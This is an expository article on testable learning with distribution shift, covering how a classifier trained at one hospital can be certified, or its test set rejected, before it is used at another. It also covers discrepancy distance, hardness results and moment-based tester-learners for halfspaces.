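# Testable learning with distribution shift: certifying a test set before trusting predictions

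## What does it mean to certify a test set before trusting predictions on it?

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) is a model in the theory of machine learning. In this model, a classifier (a rule that sorts inputs into two groups) is trained on data from one source and makes predictions about data from another. A TDS learning algorithm receives examples with known answers from the first source and examples without answers from the second. It then either outputs a classifier guaranteed to have low error on the second source or rejects the second data set as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan defined the model and gave the first efficient algorithms for it in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024), which they first circulated in 2023.

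The usual example involves two hospitals. In *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos describes a hospital A that has treatment outcomes for its patients and a hospital B that has only medical records. The task is to use A's data to decide treatments at B. This situation is fairly common. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) note that smaller hospitals often lack the data to train a complex model and increasingly look to use one trained elsewhere.

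A model trained in one place can do badly in another. *NeuroPlast* reports that when a skin-cancer classifier trained on images from Vienna was used on images from Barcelona without retraining, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Performance can also vary a lot between sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared two versions of a sepsis predictor across four US health systems. They scored each version by the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The original version scored from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another. They advise every hospital to run its own validation of the newer version too.

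That is sound advice for a hospital with labels. The Barcelona figure could be calculated only because someone had already diagnosed the Barcelona images. At hospital B, either no one has diagnosed the images, or the outcomes will arrive after the decisions that depended on them.

### The setting

Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. A labelled sample contains input-label pairs, while an unlabelled sample contains only inputs. The marginal is the distribution of the inputs, ignoring labels. A concept class is the set of candidate labelling rules against which the learner is judged. The most common class is that of halfspaces, which label a point by its side of a hyperplane. The label is the sign of w·x − τ, where the vector w sets the hyperplane's direction and the number τ sets its offset. A halfspace is homogeneous if τ is zero, so that the hyperplane passes through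 the origin, and general otherwise.

The standard theory of learning from examples is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Training and test examples come from the same distribution and are labelled by an unknown rule in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ (the "probably"), the learner must output a classifier whose error is at most ε (the "approximately"). To check the classifier, one runs it on held-back labelled examples and counts the mistakes. A few thousand examples are enough to estimate the error to within about two percentage points, whatever the distribution. Under distribution shift, this procedure measures the error at hospital A but not at hospital B. Klivans and colleagues stress that TDS learning has no such validation step, even when some rule in the class is perfect on both sources.

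Under covariate shift, only the inputs change between the two hospitals, while the rule that links a record to its outcome stays the same. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that learning in this setting is impossible in general, because the two input distributions may not overlap. If A treats only children and B only adults, A's labels may leave the rule for adults entirely undetermined. A learner that assumes nothing about B therefore needs some way to decline to predict.

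Covariate shift also assumes that one rule serves both places, and the theory has a number for how nearly this holds. For a rule f, let err(f; train) and err(f; test) be the fractions of examples it mislabels under the two distributions. The joint error is

λ = min over f in the class of [ err(f; train) + err(f; test) ].

If the best single halfspace gets 2% of cases wrong at A and 3% wrong at B, then λ is 0.05. In the realizable setting, λ is zero because some rule in the class labels both sources perfectly. In the agnostic setting, λ can take any value. Two hospitals with identical patients can still have a large λ, for instance if their doctors apply different criteria for the same diagnosis.

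### The definition

Fix a concept class, a training marginal D, an error target ε and a failure probability δ. In the realizable setting an algorithm is a TDS learner for the class under D if, for every rule f in the class and every distribution of test inputs, it takes a large enough labelled training sample and a large enough unlabelled test sample and either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier h, in such a way that two conditions hold:

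- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, then h disagrees with f on at most an ε fraction of the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the test marginal equals D, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Either condition alone is worthless. An algorithm that always rejects is perfectly sound, and one that always accepts is perfectly complete.

Soundness must hold for every distribution of test inputs, even one that an adversary picked with full knowledge of the algorithm. The definition does assume that the test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the error bound applies only to further draws from that distribution. If hospital B opens a new ward next year, last year's certificate does not cover the new patients.

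The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of both samples. Soundness bounds the probability that the algorithm accepts *and* h is bad, not the probability that h is bad given that the algorithm has accepted. If a test distribution is so unusual that the algorithm rejects 99.5% of samples from it, and δ is 1%, then the remaining 0.5% could all be wrong acceptances and the definition would still hold.

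There are no test labels here, so the failure probability δ can't be reduced in the usual way, by running the algorithm several times and keeping the classifier that does best on held-out labels. Klivans and colleagues use a vote instead. They run a learner with failure probability 0.1 a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of 1/(εδ), and reject if most runs reject. Otherwise, they label each point by a majority vote of the classifiers from the accepting runs. This multiplies the error bound by four. By an averaging argument, the fraction of points on which a good run errs more than a third of the time is at most three times the original error. On all other points the majority is almost always right, so they add at most one more multiple of that error.

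In the agnostic setting, the soundness condition bounds the test error by a function of λ, typically a constant multiple, plus ε. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose the test inputs have exactly the training marginal, and consider two cases. In the first, the test labels follow the same rule f as the training labels. In the second, every test label is flipped. The algorithm never receives test labels, so it must behave the same way in both cases. Completeness requires it to accept, and soundness in the first case, where λ is 0, requires it to output a classifier close to f. In the second case, that classifier is wrong on almost every test input. There λ is 1, because any classifier's training and test errors sum to 1, so no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most half of λ plus a small ε.

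Nobody can measure λ without test labels, because the labelled data from A show only how well the class fits A. An agnostic certificate therefore guarantees low error only if one rule does well in both places, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that condition. Klivans and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat a small λ as a reasonable assumption, as earlier work on adapting classifiers to new domains did, and describe the flipped-label world as contrived.

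The test marginal is arbitrary, but the training marginal D is known and well behaved. D is usually the standard Gaussian on d-dimensional space or the uniform distribution on the hypercube, the set of all lists of d entries that are each +1 or −1. Knowing D lets the algorithm compare the test inputs with an exact reference, and D's good behaviour ensures that a moderate number of labels narrows down the true rule. Medical records are not Gaussian, so the hospital story motivates the theorems but is not yet an application of them. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that efficient TDS learning needs some assumption on the training distribution even for halfspaces, unless certain long-open learning problems turn out to be easy.

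### A threshold on a line

When the input x is a single number, a halfspace is a threshold t that labels x as +1 if x is at least t and as −1 otherwise. Halfspaces can also point the other way, but the training labels rule those out here. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the largest input with label −1 is 0.48, and the smallest with label +1 is 0.50. Every threshold between these two inputs fits the training data perfectly, so the true t could be anywhere in that gap. The algorithm outputs the threshold 0.49. Let the error target ε be 6% and the test sample have 2,000 unlabelled points.

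Suppose 60 of those points, or 3%, fall in the gap between 0.48 and 0.50. Every consistent threshold gives −1 below the gap and +1 above it, so the output classifier and the true rule can differ only on those 60 points. The classifier's error on the sample is therefore at most 3%, and we can compute this bound without any test labels.

The guarantee concerns the distribution the test points were drawn from. If more than 6% of that distribution lay in the gap, we would expect more than 120 of the 2,000 test points to fall there, and the chance of seeing 60 (3%) or fewer would be below one in a million. So rejecting whenever more than 3% of the test points fall in the gap is sound for test distributions of any shape.

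The check is also complete. If the test inputs are uniform like the training inputs, 2% of them on average, or 40 points, fall in the gap, and more than 60 do so in roughly one sample in a thousand. This depends on the gap being narrow, which the training labels make likely. With 400 uniform training inputs, the gap around the true threshold is wider than 0.02 in fewer than one case in a hundred.

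Now suppose 60% of the test points, 1,200 of them, fall in the gap. Choosing a threshold other than 0.49 would not help. The true threshold could be at the far left of the gap, which makes all 1,200 points positive, or at the far right, which makes them all negative, and both fit the training data equally well. Whatever labels a classifier assigns to these points, at least 600 of them, or 30% of the whole test set, are wrong in one of the two cases. No classifier can guarantee an error of at most 6% here, so a sound algorithm has to reject the test set.

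Klivans and colleagues turn the same reasoning into a general algorithm. They replace the gap with the disagreement region, which is the set of points where two rules from the class give different labels even though both are very close to the learned classifier on the training distribution. The algorithm rejects the test set if more than a fraction ε/2 of its points fall in this region. For ε = 6%, this is the 3% cut-off above. On a line, the region is an interval, and checking each point takes two comparisons. In many dimensions, the region can be hard to compute and, for some classes, far too large to be useful.

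### What a rejection means, and when acceptance is due

If the 1,200 points in the gap all sit at 0.495 and the true threshold is 0.485, the classifier with threshold 0.49 labels every one of them correctly. The algorithm still rejects, and it should, because a true threshold of 0.499 would have produced identical data and an error of 60%. A rejection is evidence that the inputs have shifted, since without a shift the algorithm would reject with probability at most δ, but it does not prove that the classifier is bad. Stavropoulos describes the goal as certifying either that the test distribution differs from the training distribution or that the classifier's error on the test distribution is low.

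Harmless shift is easy to produce in real classifiers too. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features that two chest X-ray classifiers compute from an image, in directions that the final layer ignores. The predictions stayed the same up to rounding error. A monitor of a compressed version of the features raised an alarm in all six such tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. Neither monitor is a TDS learner, but an alarm, like a TDS learner's rejection, leaves its recipient unsure whether the shift is harmful.

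A rejection applies to the whole test set, so a minority of unusual patients can leave all the others without predictions. A related model, PQ learning, lets the algorithm decline to predict on individual points instead.

The completeness condition is weak in a way that matters more in practice, because it requires acceptance only when the two marginals are equal, and no two hospitals have exactly equal marginals. Suppose all 2,000 test points lie between 0.9 and 1. This shift is enormous but harmless. None of the points is in the gap, so the threshold algorithm accepts, and its classifier makes no mistakes on them. Another algorithm might first check whether the test points look uniform and reject this sample. Both satisfy the definition, and so could an algorithm that rejected every data set from every hospital. Later work therefore goes beyond this definition. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing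 for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives learners that succeed for large classes of test distributions at once, and *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives learners that accept any test distribution close enough to the training one.

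## Why not simply measure how far the test data are from the training data?

It is hard to find a distance between the training and test input distributions (the marginals) that is both relevant to the classifier's error and feasible to compute. With such a distance, an algorithm could estimate how far apart the marginals are, accept the test set if they are close and reject it otherwise. If the marginals are close and the same rule labels both sources, a classifier that does well at hospital A should do well at hospital B.

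### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions D and D′ give to the same event:

TV(D, D′) = max over events A of | D(A) − D′(A) |.

The set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong is one such event, so if the same rule labels both sources, the classifier's error differs between them by at most TV(D, D′). A check that this distance is below some small ε would be sound for any classifier and any concept class.

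Measuring the distance requires far too many samples. Suppose each patient record has 100 yes-or-no entries and the training inputs are uniform over all 2^100 possible records. Suppose also that we pick half of the possible records at random and let the test inputs be uniform over that half. The distance is 0.5, because the chosen half has probability 1 under the test distribution and 0.5 under the training distribution. But until some record turns up twice, a sample from the random half looks exactly like a sample from the whole. The chance of any repeat among N draws from M equally likely records is at most N²/(2M), which is below one in a trillion here for a billion draws. A tester needs roughly √M draws, or about 2^50, to tell the two distributions apart.

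Klivans and colleagues cite this exponential growth with the dimension as the reason that standard distribution testing does not solve their problem. The problem is even harder with Gaussian training inputs. Suppose the test distribution is uniform over M points drawn beforehand from the Gaussian. Its total variation distance from the Gaussian is 1, since a finite set of points has probability zero under the Gaussian. But M can be as large as we like, so no finite number of samples is always enough to detect the difference.

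Total variation is also too strict. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and hospital B has the same patients but an instrument that rounds to four decimal places. The distance is again 1, because every test input has at most four decimals and a training input has probability 0 of doing so. But a threshold classifier doesn't depend on the number of decimals, and rounding changes the probability of any interval by at most 0.0001, so it barely affects the classifier.

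So it makes sense to count only differences that the concept class can express. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, work out how many samples this saves. Their tester compares an unknown distribution with a reference, but it must reject only if some function in a fixed class has clearly different averages under the two. The number of samples it needs depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in the class can match coin-flip labels on m random inputs. Once m is large enough that no function in the class matches them well, about m samples suffice.

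The lower bound reuses the argument about repeats. If the class can fit coin-flip labels on m points, some rule in the class separates the points labeled heads from those labeled tails. The uniform distribution on at least one of these two groups must then differ from the reference in a way the class can express, but a tester with far fewer than √m samples would see no repeats and could not tell the two distributions apart. The number m is astronomically large for the class of all functions on 100-entry records, but grows only in proportion to the dimension d for halfspaces.

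### Discrepancy distance and the domain adaptation bound

For classification, the events that matter are those on which two rules in the class disagree. The discrepancy distance for a class C is

disc(D, D′) = max over f₁, f₂ in C of | Pr_D[f₁ ≠ f₂] − Pr_D′[f₁ ≠ f₂] |.

This distance comes from domain adaptation, the study of learning from labelled data in one domain and unlabelled data in another, without an option to reject. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) traces the theory back to Kifer and colleagues. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues developed it with closely related distances in 2006 and 2010. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced the name "discrepancy" and extended the idea from counting mistakes to other measures of loss.

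The central result bounds the test error of any classifier h in the class. Its proof uses f\*, the rule with the smallest sum of training and test error. This smallest sum is called the joint error, λ.

1. If h is wrong on a test example, then either f\* is wrong on it too or h and f\* disagree. So err(h; test) ≤ err(f\*; test) + Pr_test[h ≠ f\*].
2. Both h and f\* are in the class, so by the definition of discrepancy, Pr_test[h ≠ f\*] ≤ Pr_train[h ≠ f\*] + disc.
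3. If h and f\* disagree on a training example, one of them is wrong on it. So Pr_train[h ≠ f\*] ≤ err(h; train) + err(f\*; train).

The two errors of f\* add up to λ, and together the three steps give

err(h; test) ≤ err(h; train) + λ + disc.

If the training error is 4%, λ is 5% and the discrepancy is 3%, the test error is at most 12%. We can estimate the training error from A's labels and the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, but we cannot estimate λ.

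The bound can be very loose. Take thresholds on a line, with training inputs uniform on [0, 1] and test inputs uniform on [0.4, 0.6]. The thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 disagree on 20% of the training inputs and on all of the test inputs, so the discrepancy is 0.8. Suppose the training labels narrow the true threshold to between 0.70 and 0.72, and the algorithm outputs 0.71. Even with λ = 0, the bound allows a test error of about 80%. The actual test error is zero, because every test input is below 0.70 and any threshold between 0.70 and 0.72 labels it −1.

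More data would not help, because 0.8 is the true distance. The bound is loose because step 2 uses the worst pair in the class when it only needs to compare h and f\*. In this example, the training labels have already ruled out both members of that pair. If the test inputs were moved to [0.6, 0.8], the discrepancy would still be 0.8, but a tenth of the test points would fall between 0.70 and 0.72, and the classifier could be wrong on up to 5% of the test set. Discrepancy cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not depend on the training labels. The main remedy is localized discrepancy, which compares the learned classifier only with rules near it.

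Mansour and colleagues also proposed reducing the discrepancy by reweighting the training data to look more like the test data, and reported encouraging preliminary experiments. But reweighting can increase λ, which nobody can observe. Suppose 2% of A's patients are elderly, all of B's are, and the two hospitals' labels for elderly patients are exactly opposite. A rule that fits A's younger patients and B's elderly ones has a joint error of 0.02. If we reweight A's data until only the elderly count, the inputs may match perfectly, but λ rises to 1 and a classifier trained on the reweighted data is wrong on every patient at B.

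### Estimating discrepancy is cheap, computing it is not

Unlike total variation, discrepancy can be estimated from a reasonable number of samples. Mansour and colleagues showed that the discrepancy between two samples is close to the discrepancy between their underlying distributions, with an error controlled by the Rademacher complexity of the class on each sample. For halfspaces in d dimensions, that error shrinks roughly like the square root of d/m for samples of size m, so a hundred times as many inputs make the estimate about ten times as accurate.

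Klivans and colleagues observe that measuring this distance already gives a TDS learner. The learner finds the rule in the class with the fewest mistakes on the training sample. It then accepts the test set only if the training and test inputs have small discrepancy and the class has small Rademacher complexity on the test inputs. The second check is there because a sample can be misleading when the class is rich enough to fit random labels on it. For halfspaces, a large enough sample always passes that check.

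The resulting guarantee is a test error of at most 2λ + ε. One λ comes from the domain adaptation bound. The other covers the training error, because the best rule on the training data does at least as well there as f\*, whose training error is at most λ. If some rule fits the training data perfectly, the guarantee improves to λ + ε. A large discrepancy leads to rejection here, rather than weakening the bound as it does in domain adaptation, so the error of an accepted classifier does not grow with the discrepancy.

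This learner needs a reasonable number of samples, but it takes far too long to run. Discrepancy is defined over all pairs of rules. On a finite sample, only the different ways rules can split the points matter, but halfspaces can split 2,000 points in 20 dimensions in more than 10^47 ways. Klivans and colleagues note that every known algorithm for computing discrepancy distance takes exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees.

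Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that even a very crude estimate of the discrepancy is hard to compute in the worst case. Suppose we are given two finite sets of points in d-dimensional space, with the uniform distribution on each, and are told that their discrepancy with respect to halfspaces is either at least 1 − ε or at most ε. For every fixed ε above zero, deciding which is true is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The same holds for polynomial threshold functions of any constant degree, which label a point by the sign of a polynomial.

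The proof starts from a problem about noisy labels that Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket had shown to be NP-hard in 2018. We are given labelled points and must distinguish two cases. In one, some halfspace labels nearly all the points correctly. In the other, no quadratic threshold function does noticeably better than guessing. Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the positive points in one set and the negative points in the other, and ask for the discrepancy between the two sets. (The sets have nearly equal size, as otherwise a constant rule would beat guessing.)

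- If some halfspace is almost always right, compare it with the constant rule −1. The two disagree on nearly all the positive points and almost none of the negative ones, so the discrepancy is close to 1.
- If the discrepancy is not small, two halfspaces disagree much more often on one set than on the other. We can then predict a point's label from whether they disagree on it. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so this prediction is a quadratic threshold function, and it beats guessing. When no such function exists, the discrepancy must be small.

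An algorithm for discrepancy would therefore solve the problem about noisy labels.

The theorem concerns worst-case pairs of point sets, but TDS learning requires less. Its training marginal is a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, and the algorithm may reject any test set whose marginal differs from it. Fixing the learned classifier in advance would not by itself remove the hardness. The first case of the proof always uses the constant rule as one of its two rules, so the problem stays NP-hard even if we compare every halfspace with that rule alone. The efficient algorithms also depend on the structure of the training distribution.

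### No certificate can do without λ

Better algorithms might remove the discrepancy from the error bound, but they cannot remove λ. The two worlds described earlier, where the marginals are equal and the test labels either follow the training rule f or are all flipped, also determine how small the multiple of λ can be.

Suppose a TDS learner guarantees a test error of at most cλ + ε, where c is a constant below 1, ε is less than (1 − c)/2, and the failure probability δ is less than 1/3. When the test labels are not flipped, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, accept and output a classifier that disagrees with f on at most an ε fraction of inputs. It does so with the same probability when they are flipped, but then the classifier's error is at least 1 − ε, which exceeds the guaranteed bound of c + ε. The learner therefore breaks its guarantee with probability at least 1 − 2δ,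 which is more than δ, so c cannot be below 1. Klivans and colleagues prove essentially this statement.

Flipped labels violate covariate shift, but a small change to the example restores it. Let the test distribution be uniform over a huge finite set of points drawn at random from the Gaussian training distribution, and let the labelling rule be −f on those points and f everywhere else. This single rule labels both sources, although it is not in the class. The training sample almost surely contains none of the special points, and the test sample looks Gaussian because it has no repeats. The learner therefore has to accept, and it is wrong on almost every test point. Here too λ is close to 1, because no rule *in the class* does well on both sources.

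*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál, 2010) proves that covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough for learning to succeed if λ is large, and that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough if the inputs are too different. The option to reject solves only the problem of different inputs, because unlabelled data can reveal that difference, while a large λ can be impossible to detect from the data.

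### A benchmark without test labels

The lower bound rules out an error guarantee of cλ for any c below 1. The best general guarantee before November 2026 was λ + opt + ε, which is slightly worse than λ. Here opt is the training error of the best rule in the class. When the two hospitals have identical patients and labels, λ is twice opt, so the guarantee is about three times opt. If the best halfspace is wrong on 10% of cases, the certificate allows about 30% errors, whereas ordinary agnostic learning gets close to 10%.

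Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term. The proposal is to judge a classifier h by its shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(h) = max over f in C of ( Pr_test[h ≠ f] − err(f; train) ).

This is small if h disagrees with each rule on the test inputs about as often as that rule errs on the training labels, or less often. The formula contains no test labels. Applying it to f\* gives a two-step bound:

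err(h; test) ≤ err(f\*; test) + Pr_test[h ≠ f\*] ≤ err(f\*; test) + err(f\*; train) + SMAE(h) = λ + SMAE(h).

The bound still includes the unobservable λ, as it must, but no longer includes the classifier's training error. Stavropoulos also shows that SMAE(h) is exactly the largest amount by which the test error of h can exceed λ, over all possible labellings of the test inputs.

To make SMAE small, a learner may have to randomize its predictions. Suppose the labels at A follow a halfspace f, with a random 10% flipped, and the test inputs have the same distribution as A's. Outputting f gives an SMAE of 0.1, because the opposite rule −f is wrong on 90% of the training labels but disagrees with f on every test input. A predictor that follows f but flips its answer at random 10% of the time has an SMAE of zero, since it disagrees with every rule exactly as often as the training labels do. If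 B's labels have the same noise as A's, this randomized predictor has an error of 18%, which is below the λ of 20% but above the 10% that f achieves.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues showed in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) that an efficient algorithm for finding such predictors can be converted into an efficient agnostic learner. TDS learning with the new benchmark therefore generalizes agnostic learning, which earlier versions had not been shown to do. This also makes it at least as hard as agnostic learning. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, Stavropoulos derives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) on the running time of statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. The known algorithm takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), the same as under the older guarantee. If the training distribution does not concentrate on a few points, standard techniques can remove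 the randomness from the predictor.

The benchmark is hard to meet even when the training labels are perfect. In the earlier threshold example, the true threshold is about 0.71 and all the test inputs are between 0.4 and 0.6. The true threshold makes no training errors and labels every test point −1, while a threshold of 0.4 mislabels 31% of the training inputs and labels every test point +1. Because the two disagree on every test point, no predictor can match both. Even the best random mixture has an SMAE of about 0.35, so for any smaller ε the learner must reject this test set, although a learner that could assume λ = 0 would label it perfectly.

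This rejection depends on the sharp constant in the guarantee. If all the test labels were +1, λ would be 0.31, and predicting −1 on every point would give an error of 1. That error would violate a guarantee of λ + ε but not one of 4λ + ε, because four times 0.31 is more than 1. A larger multiple of λ gives a weaker bound on the error, but with it we can accept test sets that we would have to reject under the sharper bound.

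## Where does the idea of testing an assumption before trusting a learner come from?

TDS learning took its two conditions, soundness on every distribution and completeness on a chosen one, from an earlier model called testable learning. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) introduced that model in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* because, even when the training data and future patients come from a single hospital and the same distribution, the learning algorithm has a guarantee only if the inputs are, say, Gaussian.

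These algorithms are agnostic learners, which means the labels can be arbitrary and the goal is an error of at most opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best rule in the class. If the inputs can be arbitrary too, the known agnostic learners for halfspaces in d dimensions take time exponential in d. With Gaussian inputs, the time drops to d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For a fixed ε this is polynomial in d, so most work on agnostic learning assumes Gaussian or uniform inputs. But no finite sample can confirm that inputs are Gaussian, for the reason given earlier.

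Rubinfeld and Vasilyan pair the learner with a tester and ask for two things:

- Soundness (they call it composability): whatever the distribution of labelled examples, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error exceeds opt + ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

The tester may accept inputs that are far from Gaussian as long as the learner succeeds on them, so it doesn't have to determine whether the inputs are Gaussian.

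### Why a held-out set does not settle the matter

This hospital has labels, so it can measure the classifier's error on held-back patients. Suppose ε is 1% and the measured error is 20%. One explanation is that the inputs are Gaussian, the learner worked, and the best halfspace has an error of 19%. Completeness then requires the tester to accept. Another is that the inputs are not Gaussian, the learner failed, and some other halfspace has an error of only 2%. Soundness then requires the tester to reject. The held-out error is 20% in both cases, so the tester cannot use it to decide whether to accept.

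If a tester-learner accepts and the held-out error is 20%, the hospital can be confident that no halfspace has an error much below 19%. To do better, the hospital needs a richer class of rules or more informative records, because a better algorithm for fitting halfspaces would not help.

### Testing by moments

For halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester discards a few extreme points and computes the moments (averages of products of coordinates) of the rest. It rejects if any moment up to degree roughly 1/ε⁴ differs noticeably from its Gaussian value. The learner fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels. The tester and learner together take time d^Õ(1/ε⁴).

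In *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022) reduced this to d^Õ(1/ε²), which matches the best known agnostic learner without a tester. Their method works for any class whose rules have sandwiching polynomials, which are two low-degree polynomials that bound the rule from above and below and have a small average gap between them. This includes any function of a constant number of halfspaces and, on the hypercube, constant-depth circuits.

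For these classes, testing adds little to the computation needed for learning, but learning already requires a great deal. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even in 20 dimensions, there are more than 10^22 moments of degree up to 100.

### How many examples a tester-learner needs

Adding a test can greatly increase the running time. For convex sets under Gaussian inputs, an ordinary agnostic learner takes time d^Õ(√d/ε⁴), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that every tester-learner needs time 2^Ω(d). They found a similar gap for monotone functions on the hypercube, which are functions whose label never drops from +1 to −1 when an input entry rises from −1 to +1. So no general method, with or without held-out data, can turn every agnostic learner into a tester-learner with only a small increase in running time.

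Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari identified the quantity that decides how many examples are necessary. It is the Rademacher complexity of the class C on m inputs from the distribution D:

R_m(C, D) = average of [ max over f in C of | (1/m) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ].

Here x₁, …, x_m are random inputs from D, and each σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. If the class can fit every labelling of a typical sample, the complexity is 1. If the complexity is 0.1, then on average the best rule in the class, or its opposite, agrees with 55% of the random labels.

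If R_m is at most ε/5, then m + O(1/ε²) examples are enough for testable learning. The tester measures how well the class can fit random labels on its sample, and rejects if the fit is too good. If it accepts, every rule's training error is close to its true error, a property called uniform convergence, and the learner can safely output the rule with the fewest training mistakes. This argument ignores computing time.

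Conversely, if R_M is at least 5ε for some large enough M, a tester-learner needs on the order of √M examples. The proof adds labels to the earlier argument about repeats. Suppose the hospital's patients are uniform over M points drawn from D and labelled by coin flips. The inputs in a sample much smaller than √M look like draws from D, so the tester has to accept. The learner has no information about the labels of points it hasn't seen, so its error is close to 1/2. But the class fits random labels well enough that one of its rules has error at most 1/2 − 2ε, so the learner misses its target.

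Convex sets are an extreme case. Among 2^(cd) Gaussian points in d dimensions, for a small constant c, typically no point lies in the convex hull of the others. However the points are labeled, some convex set then contains exactly the positive ones, so opt is zero, but the learner's accuracy is still close to that of guessing.

Uniform convergence is therefore necessary and sufficient for testable learning, up to the gap between M and √M, but only sufficient for ordinary agnostic learning under a known distribution. The learner for convex sets can succeed without it because it assumes the inputs are Gaussian, and a tester cannot confirm that assumption with so few examples.

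### Polynomial time for a constant factor in the error

The exponent 1/ε² comes from requiring an error of opt + ε. In 2023, two groups independently found tester-learners for homogeneous halfspaces that run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, with an error of O(opt) + ε under Gaussian inputs. The results appear in *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces*, by Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, and *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*. If the best halfspace is wrong on 2% of cases and the hidden constant is 5, the certificate allows an error of 10% plus ε.

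The earlier moment tests ignored the labels and examined all the inputs at once. Gollakota and colleagues first use the labels to find a candidate halfspace by gradient descent, which adjusts the hyperplane step by step to reduce a smoothed count of mistakes. They then test the moments of the inputs in a narrow band around the candidate's hyperplane. If the moments pass, any candidate the descent converges to must be at a small angle to the best halfspace. A further test checks that halfspaces separated by a small angle disagree on few inputs.

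Low-degree moments are enough because the band is known. The algorithm can count the inputs in the band directly, so it needs the moments only to determine roughly how those inputs are spread out within it.

For general halfspaces, the guarantee is weaker. *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) achieves an error of Õ(√opt) + ε in polynomial time, and √opt is 10% when opt is 1%. The paper leaves open whether an error of O(opt) + ε is achievable in polynomial time.

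### One tester for many distributions

A tester that compares moments with those of a Gaussian will reject many other distributions on which the learner would do well. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) gives a universal tester, which accepts every distribution in a broad family. The combined tester-learner still runs in polynomial time and achieves error O(opt) + ε for homogeneous halfspaces.

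The learner needs to know that the inputs in the band are not squeezed together in any direction v along the hyperplane. Let Z be the square of an input's coordinate in direction v. A classical inequality gives

Pr[ Z > E[Z]/2 ] ≥ (1/4) · E[Z]² / E[Z²].

If E[Z²] is at most three times E[Z]², as for a Gaussian coordinate, then at least a twelfth of the inputs have Z above half its average. So the tester has to bound the ratio of E[Z²] to E[Z]² in every direction v. It can't check infinitely many directions one by one, but the bound is an inequality between polynomials in v, so it can search for a sum-of-squares proof. Such a proof writes the difference between the two sides as a sum of squared polynomials, which shows that the difference is never negative. If a low-degree proof exists, a standard optimization method finds one in polynomial time.

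One does exist if the inputs satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which says that a function that changes slowly from point to point cannot vary much overall. Two distant clumps of patients violate it, because a function can be constant on each clump and change only in the empty space between them. The goal was to cover all log-concave distributions, whose density is e^(−V) for a convex function V. These include Gaussians and the uniform distribution on any convex body. Covering them all required the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995, which states that after rescaling, all log-concave distributions satisfy a Poincaré inequality with the same constant in every dimension.

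Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec proved the conjecture in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (2026), with most of the ideas coming from ChatGPT. The universal tester therefore now covers all log-concave distributions with mean zero and identity covariance. A month earlier, *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) had proved, without assuming the conjecture, that the moment bounds of these distributions have sum-of-squares proofs.

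Similar proofs can help with other classes. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) sketches how to build testable learners from learners for sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

### What changes when the data shift

Testable learning is trivial without label noise. Because opt is zero, the hospital can run any learner that works under the assumed distribution, measure its error on held-back patients and accept if the error is small enough. Work on testable learning therefore concentrates on noisy labels.

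When the classifier is meant for hospital B, the same check measures its error at a different hospital. Klivans and colleagues prove that no other efficient check can replace it in general, because TDS learning of convex sets and monotone functions takes exponential time even without noise.

The two certificates also provide different guarantees. In testable learning, the hospital can measure its classifier's error, and the certificate guarantees that no rule in the class is much better. In TDS learning, the certificate has to bound the classifier's error.

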